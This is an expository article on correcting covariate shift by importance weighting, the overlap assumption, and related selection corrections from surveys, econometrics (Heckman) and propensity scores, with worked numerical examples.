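# Covariate shift correction by importance weighting and the overlap assumption

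## Covariate shift and the idea of reweighting

Covariate shift occurs when a model's inputs have a different distribution in deployment than in training, while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. In statistics, a covariate is an input variable, such as a patient's age or the brightness of a pixel; the label is what the model has to predict. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hospitals whose patients differ in demographic make-up, although the same symptoms point to the same disease in each. The term goes back to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000), as does the standard remedy in machine learning, which weights each training example in proportion to how common its input is in deployment relative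 to training. Survey statisticians were already weighting their respondents in much the same way.

The training data come from a source distribution S and the deployment data from a target distribution T. Each is a joint distribution over an input x and a label y, and each splits into the density of the inputs and the distribution of the label given the input:

p_S(x, y) = p_S(x) · p_S(y|x)

p_T(x, y) = p_T(x) · p_T(y|x)

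Under covariate shift, p_S(x) and p_T(x) differ, but p_S(y|x) and p_T(y|x) are the same function, written p(y|x). Some assumption linking source and target is necessary. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) point out in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* that if the two may differ in any way, labelled source data do not determine the right predictions for the target. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives a pathological example in which the pictures of cats and dogs stay the same but every label flips. Unlabelled pictures from deployment would look the same as before, so no method could detect the change, let alone correct for it.

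Label shift and concept shift are related problems with similar names. In label shift, the distribution of labels changes while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs given the label, stays fixed, as when a disease becomes more common but still causes the same symptoms. In concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes. For example, people in different parts of the United States use different names for soft drinks.

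### Loss, risk and a two-group example

A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad a model f's prediction f(x) is when the true label is y. Regression usually uses the squared difference. A simple loss for classification is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes the average loss an error rate. The risk of a model is its expected loss over a distribution, so every model has a source risk, E_S[ℓ(f(x), y)], and a target risk, E_T[ℓ(f(x), y)], which is the one that matters when the model is deployed.

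Nobody can compute the source risk or the target risk exactly, because the distributions are unknown. The usual substitute is the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the n training examples. Empirical risk minimization picks the model with the smallest empirical risk from some class of models. For a model fixed in advance, the empirical risk is an unbiased estimate of the source risk, meaning that it is right on average over many repeated samples. Under covariate shift, however, it is generally a biased estimate of the target risk, and Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) note in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that minimizing it does not necessarily produce a model with a small target risk.

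Suppose young people make up 80% of the source population and 20% of the target population, old people make up the rest of each, and the populations differ in no other way. A classifier errs on 10% of the young and 30% of the old. Its source error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%, and its target error is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%. A developer who tested it on fresh source data would expect 14% error on the target but get 26%, even though the classifier's error rate within each group is the same in both populations.

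The mismatch can also lead to the wrong choice of model. Suppose a second classifier errs on 20% of each group, so its error is 20% in both the source and the target. With plentiful source data, empirical risk minimization selects the first classifier because its source error is six percentage points lower, even though its target error is six points higher.

### The importance-weighting identity

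The correction rests on one piece of algebra, which rewrites the target risk as an average over the source. Define the importance weight, or density ratio, as

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x).

This is the number of times more common an input is in the target than in the source. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, set out the derivation line by line, going from the weighted source average to the target risk. It is easier to see where the assumptions enter by going the other way. By definition, the target risk is

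E_T[ℓ(f(x), y)] = ∫∫ ℓ(f(x), y) · p_T(x) · p_T(y|x) dy dx.

Covariate shift says that p_T(y|x) equals p_S(y|x), so the source version can take its place:

= ∫∫ ℓ(f(x), y) · p_T(x) · p_S(y|x) dy dx.

Next, multiply and divide by p_S(x):

= ∫∫ ℓ(f(x), y) · [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] · p_S(x) · p_S(y|x) dy dx.

This step needs common support, also called overlap: every region of inputs that has positive probability in the target must have positive probability in the source too. Otherwise the division is by zero somewhere that matters. The bracket is w(x), and the last two factors together are the joint source distribution, so the whole expression is

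= E_S[w(x) · ℓ(f(x), y)].

Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009) include the same condition on support when they state the result in *Discriminative Learning under Covariate Shift*. The condition requires only that the source cover every input that can occur in the target. Inputs that occur only in the source are not a problem because they get a weight of zero.

The identity does not require ℓ to be a loss or f to be a good model. Zhang and colleagues state it for any integrable function of x and y, so the same weights can correct an average label or a gradient as well as an error rate. Replacing the loss with the constant 1 shows that the average weight over the source distribution is 1, which is a useful check.

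In the two-group example, the weight of a young person is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and that of an old person is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted source error is 0.8 × 0.25 × 10% + 0.2 × 4 × 30% = 2% + 24% = 26%, which is the true target error. For example, suppose the source sample has 800 young people, with 80 errors, and 200 old people, with 60 errors. Weighting turns the 80 errors into 20 and the 60 into 240, which gives 260 errors out of 1,000, or 26%. The second classifier has a weighted error of 20%, so comparing weighted errors ranks the two classifiers correctly without using any target labels.

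### Training with weights

Importance-weighted risk minimization applies the identity to training. It takes labelled examples (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n) from the source and unlabelled inputs from the target. The procedure has three steps.

1. Compute or estimate the weight w(x_i) of every source example, by comparing source inputs with target inputs. Labels play no part here.
2. Choose the model f that minimizes the weighted empirical risk, (1/n) · Σ w(x_i) · ℓ(f(x_i), y_i), where the sum runs over the source examples.
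3. Apply that model to target inputs as one would any other. The weights have done their work and play no role in prediction.

When the shift only changes the shares of a few known groups, the first step, finding the weights, requires only counting and dividing. With images or long medical records, it is a hard estimation problem. The second step is ordinary training with each example's loss multiplied by its weight, which for squared loss and a linear model is weighted least squares. If the weights are exact, the weighted empirical risk of any model fixed in advance is an unbiased estimate of its target risk.

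*Introduction and Problem Formulation*, the opening chapter of Sugiyama and Kawanabe's textbook on covariate shift, illustrates the effect of the weights by fitting a straight line to samples from a curve. The training inputs lie on the left of the graph and the test inputs on the right, and their densities overlap in the middle. Ordinary least squares gives a line that fits the training points well but misses the test points. The density ratio is almost zero for training points below about x = 1.2, so the weighted fit nearly ignores them and depends on the points in the middle. The resulting line predicts the test points well. No straight line follows the whole curve, and the weights determine where the fit is close. They add no information about the curve further to the right. The weighted line does well there because the curve happens to continue in roughly the direction it has in the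 middle.

### Resampling instead of weighting

A developer can also use the same ratios to change the make-up of the training set and leave the loss unchanged. From the 1,000 source examples above, the developer could keep all 200 old people and a random 50 of the young, which gives the target's 20/80 mix but discards three quarters of the data. Or the developer could keep all 800 young people and include each old person 16 times. The developer could also draw examples at random during training, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Copies add no new information, because the sample still contains only 200 different old people.

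Weighting and resampling aim at the same expected loss, but they can behave differently under stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which updates the model after each example or small batch. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, analysed a population of two groups. If a group has share a in the target and share f in the source, its squared gradient is multiplied by a²/f under weighting and by a under resampling in the variance of a single-example update. For the old people in the example, these factors are 3.2 and 0.8. Under weighting, an old person is drawn only one time in five, and the resulting step is four times the normal size.

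Steps that large can move training away from a good minimum. An and colleagues built a problem with a single parameter and two minima, one for each group. The better minimum belonged to a group that made up 60% of the target but 10% of the source, which gave it a weight of 6. Under their simplified stability conditions, training stays near a group's minimum if the learning rate, which scales every step, is at most 2 divided by the group's weight. Under resampling, the limit is 2 whatever the source shares are. At a learning rate of 0.5, above the weighted limit of one third, the weighted run started next to the better minimum and ended at the worse one, while the resampled run stayed near the better one. Lowering the rate does not always prevent this, since in a second toy problem the weighted run also left the better minimum at a rate of 0.12. These losses are artificial, designed so that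 the mathematics could be solved, and the size of the effect in them is weak evidence of its size in a real network. But resampling also did better than weighting in the same paper's experiments on regression, classification and reinforcement learning.

### What can go wrong

The identity is exact, so when the correction fails, the problem is with the assumption about p(y|x), the weights, or the support of the source data.

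If p(y|x) differs between source and target, the weights correct for the difference in inputs but not for the difference in p(y|x). Suppose old people in the target have a form of the disease that the classifier misses more often, so that it errs on 50% of them instead of 30%. The true target error is then 42%, but the weighted source error is still 26%, and no amount of source data or unlabelled target data would reveal the discrepancy. Dive into Deep Learning describes a similar case, in which a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men used university students as healthy controls because healthy older men were hard to recruit. The textbook treats this as extreme covariate shift that the usual methods probably could not correct. The relation between inputs and labels had arguably changed as well, since in the startup's data a sample with the hormone levels of an older man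 nearly always came from a patient.

Weighting can also introduce problems. The weights are usually estimates, and errors in them affect the result. For example, a developer who put the old at 60% of the target instead of 80% would use weights of 0.5 and 3 and arrive at an error of 22%. Even exact weights can cause difficulty, because a few source examples with very large weights may dominate the sum, and the fitted model then depends heavily on which examples happened to be sampled. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, analysed this for a linear regression with two groups. With a limited sample, the best group share to weight towards lies between the source share and the target share, and it approaches the target share only as the sample grows. Some of the variation in the weights may be unnecessary, since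 a shift in an input unrelated to the label still changes them. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, observe that such a shift can raise the variance of the weighted loss even when the ratio is known. Common support does not guarantee bounded weights either. Liu and colleagues give a case on the interval from 0 to 1, with a uniform source density and a target density of −log(x), in which the ratio grows without limit as x approaches 0.

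Where the target contains inputs that the source lacks, the ratio is formally infinite, but no source example receives that weight, so the weighted sum omits that part of the target. Suppose the target is 10% children, 20% young adults and 70% old people, and the source contains no children. The weights are now 0.25 for young adults and 3.5 for old people, and the weighted source error is 23%. The true target error could be anything from 23% to 33%, depending on the classifier's error rate on children.

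## When the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed

Importance weighting assumes that p(y|x) is the same in the source and the target. This assumption can't be justified by algebra, so a developer has to look for a justification in how the data came about, that is, in what causes what and why the two populations differ.

### Causal and anticausal prediction

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) use the direction of causation to work out when the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed. They consider a single cause and a single effect, which is a function of the cause and random noise. The function and the noise together determine p(effect | cause), which they call the mechanism. They assume that no hidden variable influences both cause and effect, and that the mechanism and the distribution of the cause carry no information about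 each other, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Their example is splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin the RNA copies of genes. The basic machinery may be much the same in two species even though their genomes differ.

If the inputs cause the label, p(y|x) is the mechanism. A change in p(x) then gives no reason to think that p(y|x) has changed, and the result is covariate shift. Schölkopf and colleagues call this causal prediction. In anticausal prediction the label causes the inputs. When someone means to write a 7, the intention produces the movement of the hand and so the image, and a program that reads the digit is working back from effect to cause. The mechanism is now p(x|y), and the quantity the program needs follows from Bayes' rule:

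p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x).

If the digits become more or less common, p(y) changes, and in general p(y|x) changes with it.

"No reason to expect a change" is weaker than a guarantee, since a new treatment could alter both a disease's course and the mix of patients. The paper's evidence is also indirect. If p(x) carries no information about p(y|x), extra unlabelled inputs should not improve a model that predicts effects from causes, though they may help one that predicts causes from effects (the anticausal direction). Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against published results on 31 regression datasets, which they sorted by causal direction beforehand. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156) and made little difference on the nine causal ones (p = 0.65). These results fit the prediction, but sorting the datasets required judgement, and a null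 result on nine datasets is weak evidence of no effect. The comparisons also didn't involve any shift, so they support the independence assumption without showing that p(y|x) stays fixed when p(x) changes.

### A diagnostic test at two prevalences

A diagnostic test is an anticausal case. The label is whether a person has the disease, and the input is the test result, which the disease influences. Suppose the test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that 90% of diseased people test positive, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that 95% of healthy people test negative. These two figures determine p(x|y), which is the same in the source and the target. The prevalence is 5% in the source and 30% in the target.

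| Per 10,000 people | Source (5% prevalence) | Target (30% prevalence) |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, test positive | 450 | 2,700 |
| Healthy, test positive | 475 | 350 |
| Diseased, test negative | 50 | 300 |
| Healthy, test negative | 9,025 | 6,650 |
| Chance of disease after a positive result | 49% | 89% |
| Chance of disease after a negative result | 0.6% | 4.3% |

The probability of disease given a positive result is 450/925, or about 49%, in the source and 2,700/3,050, or about 89%, in the target. So p(y|x) changes substantially even though the test works the same way in both.

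Weights based on the test result would not repair this. Positives make up 9.25% of the source and 30.5% of the target, so each positive gets a weight of about 3.3 and each negative about 0.77. The weighted source data have the right share of positives, but still only 49% of them have the disease, and the estimated target prevalence is 15% instead of 30%. The appropriate weights depend on the label and are 0.30/0.05 = 6 for diseased people and 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74 for healthy ones. With these weights, 89% of positives in the source data have the disease, as in the target. The developer does not need to know the target prevalence in advance. If sensitivity and specificity are fixed, a prevalence of π produces a positive rate of 0.9π + 0.05(1 − π), so a rate of 30.5% implies that π is 30%.

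### Where the change enters

Amos Storkey had already described both cases in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009). Storkey draws each kind of shift as a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects and the variable whose distribution changes shown darker. For covariate shift, the arrow runs from x to y and x is dark. Storkey gives the example of predicting whether people will have lung cancer in five years from their present smoking habits. Future cancer cannot cause present habits, and if a public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, the risk for a person with given habits should stay the same. (Storkey sets aside possible confounders.) For label shift, which Storkey calls prior probability shift, the arrow runs from y to x and y is dark, as when spam becomes a larger share of email.

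Other graphs in the chapter fit neither pattern. In domain shift, the measurement changes, as when a camera moves from a well-lit place to a dark one and the same pixel values stand for different scenes. The label may still depend on the scene in the same way, but p(y|x) changes because x is the pixels. In source component shift, which Storkey thinks may be the most common kind, the data come from several sources whose proportions change, such as the factories that supply a retailer. p(y|x) can then change with the proportions unless the inputs identify the factory.

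Selection deserves separate treatment because it can produce covariate shift whichever way causation runs. Let v = 1 mean that an example entered the training data. Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x, v = 1) = p(y|x) · p(v = 1 | x, y) / p(v = 1 | x).

If selection depends on x alone, the two selection probabilities are equal and cancel, so the training data have the same p(y|x) as the population. Suppose a clinic refers everyone with a positive test to a hospital, but only one in ten of those with a negative test. Disease prevalence is 5% among the clinic's patients and about 25% among those referred, but the probability of disease given a positive result is 49% in both groups. In the earlier example, the disease itself became more common, and this probability rose to 89%. Both examples are anticausal and use the same test, so the causal direction alone does not determine whether p(y|x) stays fixed;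 it also depends on what changed.

In *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline simulated a similar contrast. Their model predicts tumour volume from a CT image, which depends on both the tumour and the dose of a contrast agent. If researchers discard images for how they look, such as noisy ones, p(y|x) stays the same. If patients given a low dose are less likely to enter the dataset, p(y|x) changes, because a given brightness now tends to go with a different dose and therefore a different tumour size. Selection on variables missing from x is an old problem in surveys and econometrics.

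### Dependence on the recorded inputs

The dose example shows that covariate shift is a property of a particular list of inputs. Let u be a variable that influences the label but is absent from x. Then

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, u) · p(u|x),

where the sum runs over the values of u. Even if p(y|x, u) is the same in both populations, p(y|x) generally changes when p(u|x) does.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) constructs such a case with a model that predicts employment, trained on data from West Virginia and applied in Maryland. People in Maryland tend to have more education, and education affects employment. If the developer leaves education out of the inputs, the difference in education becomes a difference in p(y|x). As an invented example, suppose that at a given age 80% of graduates and 60% of other people have jobs in both states, and that graduates make up 20%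 of people that age in West Virginia and 40% in Maryland. When education is an input, p(y|x) is the same in both states, but when it is left out, the employment rate at that age is 64% in West Virginia and 68% in Maryland, and no weighting by age can close the gap.

Adding an input can restore the assumption. Suppose two hospitals enter a zero whenever a measurement is missing, but one skips the measurement more often, so a zero means different things in each. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) proves that covariate shift holds again once the inputs include indicators of which values are missing, if missingness is random or depends only on variables that are always recorded. But some inputs can break the assumption. For example, a symptom is an effect of the disease, so if doctors in the target record it differently, including it can make p(y|x) differ between source and target.

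How often p(y|x) shifts therefore probably varies with the type of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which covers 7,650 pairs of source and target regions in three tabular datasets, takes as a premise that such shifts are common in tables because of missing variables and hidden confounders. It also assumes that most shifts in computer vision are in p(x), since careful people label the same picture the same way. These premises are consistent with the algebra, because a photograph usually contains most of what determines its label, whereas a few columns about a person usually do not.

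### Why unlabelled target data cannot test the assumption

Unlabelled target inputs provide information only about p_T(x). Any p_T(y|x) can be combined with any p_T(x), so the observed inputs are equally probable under every p_T(y|x). In the diagnostic example, a developer who sees the positive rate rise from 9.25% to 30.5% cannot tell whether the disease has spread, which would imply a prevalence of 30%, or a clinic has referred people on the basis of their results, which would imply 15%. Label shift can be ruled out by some observations, since with this test it requires a positive rate between 5% and 90%. Covariate shift is compatible with any input distribution, but without common support the source p(y|x) is undefined for some target inputs, so, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out, the size of its change there is also undefined.

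More source data cannot show that p(y|x) stays fixed either, because a model can be highly accurate on fresh source examples whatever p(y|x) is in the target. Storkey warns against taking good performance without a shift as a sign that a model will perform well under one. Differences in p(y|x) among several source populations are a reason to doubt that it will stay fixed in the target, but agreement among them does not prove that the next population will have the same p(y|x).

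A few target labels can reveal a large change in the relation between inputs and labels. Among 20 target patients with positive tests, a developer should find about 10 with the disease under covariate shift and about 18 under label shift, with chance variation of around two either way, so 20 labels would usually be enough to tell the two apart. Smaller changes take many more labels to detect. If the true share of positive-testing patients with the disease had moved only from 49% to 55%, it would take about 280 labelled positives for the gap to equal two standard errors. With many inputs, there are also few labels for each combination of input values, so in practice a developer compares average errors and may miss changes that cancel out.

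Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, derived a general version of this trade-off for linear regression. They suppose that a developer has trained two models on different subsets of the inputs and wants to know which is better in the target. The number of target labels required grows in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the models' target risks, and no algorithm can choose reliably with fewer than that order of labels. When Δ is small, the choice therefore requires many labels, but choosing the worse model increases the target risk by only Δ.

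### Mixed directions and annotated labels

In real datasets, the inputs are rarely all causes or all effects of the label. In predicting diabetes, for example, education and past smoking are plausibly causes, while high blood pressure is plausibly an effect. Obesity is both, since it raises the risk of diabetes and insulin treatment can add weight. With such a mixture, neither p(y|x) nor p(x|y) is a mechanism in the sense of Schölkopf and colleagues, who labeled datasets they could not classify as "unclear".

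A change in a hidden common cause can also change the relation between inputs and labels. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) compares three causal graphs with an unobserved variable u whose distribution changes. If u affects only x, and x causes y, p(y|x) stays fixed. If u affects only y, and y causes x, p(x|y) stays fixed. If u affects both x and y, both conditional distributions can change. The distribution of x and y given u stays the same, but someone who cannot observe u can make little use of this.

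Defenders of the causal approach can correctly reply that it was never meant to apply to every list of inputs. A developer who knows the causal graph can look for a subset of the inputs for which p(y|x) should stay fixed. This subset may include effects of the label, as long as the way they arise does not change. However, few developers have the knowledge this requires.

Labels written by annotators are a debated case. An annotator looks at a finished image and types "7", so the image causes the recorded label, even if an intention to write a 7 caused the image. On this view, p(y|x) describes the annotator's behaviour, which should stay fixed as long as the annotators and their instructions do. One objection is that the recorded label is only a proxy for what the writer meant. Another is that an annotator who expects many 7s may read an unclear stroke as a 7.

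The causal direction hardly matters for clear images and matters most for inputs that leave the label in doubt, such as blurred digits and borderline scans. When the input almost settles the label, a change in prevalence changes p(y|x) very little. For example, if the diagnostic test had a sensitivity and a specificity of 99.99%, the probability of disease after a positive result would be 99.8% at 5% prevalence and 99.98% at 30%.

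### Do causal inputs predict more stably?

If mechanisms are stable, a model that uses only the causes of the label should generalize better to new populations than one that uses every input. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tabular classification tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. Each task divides naturally into domains; for diabetes, the domains are racial groups. They sorted the inputs using published research and expert advice. The "causal" set contained only inputs that almost certainly affect the label and are unlikely to be affected by it. The wider "arguably causal" set added inputs whose causal role is uncertain and inputs that both affect the label and are affected by it. For diabetes, the causal set had 4 of the 25 inputs and the arguably causal set had 17. They trained about 42,000 models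 for the main comparison.

Models using all inputs had the highest accuracy, within error bars, in all 16 tasks, in both the original and new domains. In 7 tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less than that of the strictly causal models. In the 5 tasks whose inputs included clear effects of the label, adding these effects to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain, although models using only the effects sometimes did extremely badly there.

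The strict comparison provides limited evidence because the causal set had only 5 of 7,491 inputs in the two intensive-care tasks, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the causal models often did little more than predict the most common label. The arguably causal models are a fairer test. Their drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the full models in 15 tasks, so leaving out the other inputs did not visibly improve stability. A drop in accuracy is also an imperfect measure of change in p(y|x), since accuracy can fall under pure covariate shift, as it did in the two-group example.

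Nastl and Hardt accept the causal theory but question whether its assumptions hold in data like theirs. A cause may have different effects in different places, and they cite evidence that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California. They also suggest that if the domains are positive reweightings of one another, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This holds only if the reweighting depends on the inputs alone, which is covariate shift on the full set of inputs.

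Reddy and colleagues explain the same result by hidden confounding. An input that does not cause the label can still carry information about an unobserved variable that does, and discarding that input makes p(y|x) more sensitive to changes in the unobserved variable. In their simulation, y rises with x within every environment, but a regression on x alone, fitted to the pooled data, slopes downwards. Adding an input informative about the hidden variable improves predictions in new environments. This reverses the employment example, as if a proxy for education were added back to the inputs.

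Newer evidence is mixed. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports high accuracy on shifted data for a model restricted to direct causes, but the version with all variables did even better. *CAFE* (2026) reports more favorable results for a system that uses an estimated causal structure to guide the construction of new features. Under artificial shifts, its performance fell roughly a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based systems. It kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance on census data that shifted from California to Texas and Ohio and from 2014 to 2018. The artificial shifts preserved the mechanism by design, so they cannot show that real mechanisms are stable. The census results are more relevant, but CAFE uses causal structure only as a guide, whereas Nastl and Hardt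 tested a strict restriction to causes, so both results can be right.

The size of the shift may account for much of the disagreement. Kostin and colleagues work through a linear example with two causes of the label and two effects. Both causes and one of the effects shift by t, while the other effect keeps its relation to the label. However large the shift, the expected squared error in the target is 1 for a model that uses only the causes and 1/2 for one that adds the stable effect. A model that uses all four inputs has an expected squared error of 1/3 + t²/9. It has the lowest error of the three until t reaches about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the noise, and it beats the causes-only model until t reaches about 2.4 times the standard deviation. Natural shifts in tabular benchmarks may often fall below such thresholds.

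In the same example, Kostin and colleagues' procedure for choosing among the models did poorly at medium shifts with four target labels and much better with eight. In their experiment on real gene-expression data, no set of inputs passed a standard test of stability across the source populations, so they trained a model on each of the 512 possible subsets and used labelled target examples to choose among them.

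## Correcting unrepresentative samples in surveys and econometrics

Survey statisticians, economists and medical researchers worked on unrepresentative samples long before machine learning researchers did, and each field developed its own terms. Their methods differ mainly in what the researcher knows about how people entered the sample.

### Weighting by inverse selection probabilities

Survey designers often give some people a higher chance of selection than others, for example to get enough respondents from a small region. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed an estimator that undoes the imbalance. Let π_k be the probability that unit k of the population enters the sample. In the notation of *Unequal probability sampling*, a chapter of an online textbook, each sampled unit gets a design weight of 1/π_k, and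 the estimated population total of a variable y is

Ŷ = Σ y_k / π_k,

where the sum runs over the sample. A person with a one in fifty chance of selection stands for fifty people.

To see that the estimate is unbiased, let v_k be 1 if unit k enters the sample and 0 otherwise. The sum can then run over the whole population, and only the v_k are random:

E[Ŷ] = E[Σ v_k · y_k / π_k] = Σ E[v_k] · y_k / π_k

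= Σ π_k · y_k / π_k = Σ y_k.

The proof requires every π_k to be positive, which is the survey version of common support, but it needs no assumption about y. Even if people with a high y were more likely to enter the sample, the estimate would be right on average, because the designer knows each person's probability of being sampled.

The link to the density ratio comes from Bayes' rule. Take the population as the target and the sample as the source, and suppose that selection depends on x. Then

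p_S(x) = p(x | v = 1) = p(v = 1 | x) · p_T(x) / p(v = 1),

and rearranging gives

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x) = p(v = 1) / p(v = 1 | x).

The numerator is the overall sampling rate, which is the same for everyone, so w(x) is proportional to the inverse selection probability. In the earlier example, suppose the population has 1,000 young and 4,000 old people, and 800 of the young and 200 of the old enter the sample. The selection probabilities are 0.8 and 0.05 and the overall rate is 0.2, so the weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.2/0.05 = 4, as before.

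Few surveys of people meet these conditions, because the designer decides whom to contact but not who answers. Statisticians therefore estimate the probability of a response, or adjust the weights until the sample matches census figures on characteristics such as age and education. Both approaches assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who answer resemble those who don't. This is the covariate shift assumption, and knowing the probability of contacting each person no longer protects against its failure.

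### Heckman's correction for unobserved selection

Economists often have good reason to doubt that assumption. A survey can record what employed women earn, but not what other women would earn if they worked, and women's reasons for working may be related to the wages they are offered. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper whose final version appeared in *Econometrica* in 1979, lists union members, migrants and trainees as similar cases. According to Heckman, most competent analysts knew of the problem, but the usual practice was to ignore it in the estimates and add a verbal caution.

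Heckman's model has one equation for the outcome and one for selection:

y = x·β + u

v = 1 if z·γ + ε > 0, and v = 0 otherwise.

Here x contains the variables that affect the outcome, z those that affect selection, and u and ε are unobserved. The researcher sees y only when v = 1. Among the selected people, the average outcome is

E[y | x, z, v = 1] = x·β + E[u | ε > −z·γ].

If u and ε are correlated, the last term isn't zero and changes with z. An ordinary regression on the selected sample leaves it out, so Heckman treats selection bias as a case of an omitted variable. If u and ε are jointly normal and ε has a variance of 1, the omitted term has a known form:

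E[u | ε > −z·γ] = ρσ · λ(z·γ), where λ(t) = φ(t) / Φ(t).

Here ρ is the correlation between u and ε, σ is the standard deviation of u, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. The probability of selection is Φ(z·γ). The inverse Mills ratio, λ, is near zero for people who were almost certain to be selected and grows as selection becomes less likely. The correction takes two steps.

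1. Fit a probit model, which predicts v from z using the function Φ. This requires data on z for unselected people too.
2. Compute λ for each selected person and regress y on x and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the other coefficients estimate β for the whole population.

As an invented example, suppose potential hourly wages average $20 with a standard deviation of $6, both for mothers of young children and for other women. The correlation ρ is 0.5 in both groups, and 50% of the mothers work, against 80% of the others. λ is then about 0.80 for the mothers and 0.35 for the others, so observed wages average 20 + 3 × 0.80 = $22.39 and 20 + 3 × 0.35 = $21.05 (from unrounded values of λ). The mothers appear to earn more, although the two groups have the same potential wages. If ρ were negative, they would appear to earn less, and Heckman warns that such a gap need not be evidence of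 discrimination.

Weighting on x cannot correct this, because selection has changed the distribution of y at each x. The average wage of all working women in the example is $21.57. Weighting each group by the inverse of its employment rate raises the average to $21.72, further from the true $20. Heckman's method works here because a line through the two group averages, plotted against λ, has a slope of $3 and reaches $20 where λ is zero.

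That calculation relies on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some variable affects selection but not the outcome. In the example, having young children affects whether a woman works but not the wage she could earn. If children also affected wages, say through years out of work, there would be three unknowns (the average wage, the effect of children and ρσ) and only two observed averages. With more variation in z, the model can be estimated without an exclusion restriction, but then only the curvature of λ distinguishes selection from a direct effect of the same variables. As the selection probability goes from 10% to 50%, λ departs from a straight line in z·γ by at most about 3% of its range. This makes λ hard to separate from x in the regression, so the estimates become imprecise.

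Critics also object to the assumption of normal errors, since a different joint distribution would imply a different correction term and the researcher never sees the outcomes that could show which distribution is right. Ordinary standard errors are wrong as well, because λ is estimated and the error variance differs between people. Good exclusion restrictions are hard to find. *Is the Magic Still There*, a review of the method's use in criminology, notes that criminologists first applied it to sentencing, where a series of formal decisions leaves a non-random subset of cases. Most facts that influence whether a case reaches sentencing could plausibly influence the sentence too.

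When Heckman applied his method to a 1967 survey of women aged 30 to 44, selection bias appeared important for the hours they worked, but he found little evidence of it for hourly wages. The estimates were sensitive to how the model treated previous work experience. Even so, the method is designed to correct for hidden selection, whereas weighting on x assumes there is none.

### The propensity score

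In medicine and social science, a similar problem arises when researchers compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. Everyone has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without it, but researchers observe only one. The outcomes of the treated people are thus a sample, usually unrepresentative, of everyone's outcomes under treatment. In 1983 Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin defined the propensity score e(x), the probability of receiving the treatment given the characteristics x. Weighting each treated person by 1/e(x) is the Horvitz–Thompson method with e(x) in place of π_k.

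Rosenbaum and Rubin showed that people with the same propensity score have the same distribution of x whether or not they received the treatment, because once the score is fixed, x provides no further information about who was treated. If treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes among people with the same x, it is also unrelated to them among people with the same score. A researcher can therefore compare people on a single number, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) introduces the score as a tool for dimension reduction. But the researcher still has to estimate the score, e(x), from all the characteristics, which remains difficult when there are many.

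Source and target are often separate groups, such as patients at two hospitals, and neither is a sample from the other. The same idea applies if a developer pools the two datasets and lets e(x) be the probability that an example with input x comes from the source. If the datasets are the same size, w(x) = (1 − e(x)) / e(x). In the earlier example, 80% of the young people in the pool come from the source, so their weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Researchers use the same odds to reweight untreated people so that they resemble the treated.

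The terms of the different fields correspond roughly as follows.

| Survey sampling | Econometrics | Treatment effects | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Selected sample | Treated people | Source |
| Population | Population | Everyone in the study | Target |
| Inclusion probability | Probit probability of selection | Propensity score | Selection probability |
| Design weight | Inverse Mills ratio, as an added variable instead of a weight | Inverse propensity weight | Importance weight |
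| Ignorable nonresponse | Selection on observables, which Heckman's model does without | Unconfoundedness | Fixed relation between inputs and labels |
| Every unit can enter the sample | A linear model extrapolates | Positivity | Common support |

Bianca Zadrozny introduced the problem of sample selection bias to machine learning in 2004, in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*. Zadrozny described each example by its input, its label and whether it was selected, and focused on the case where selection depends only on the input. In that case, the correct weight for each example is the inverse of its selection probability.

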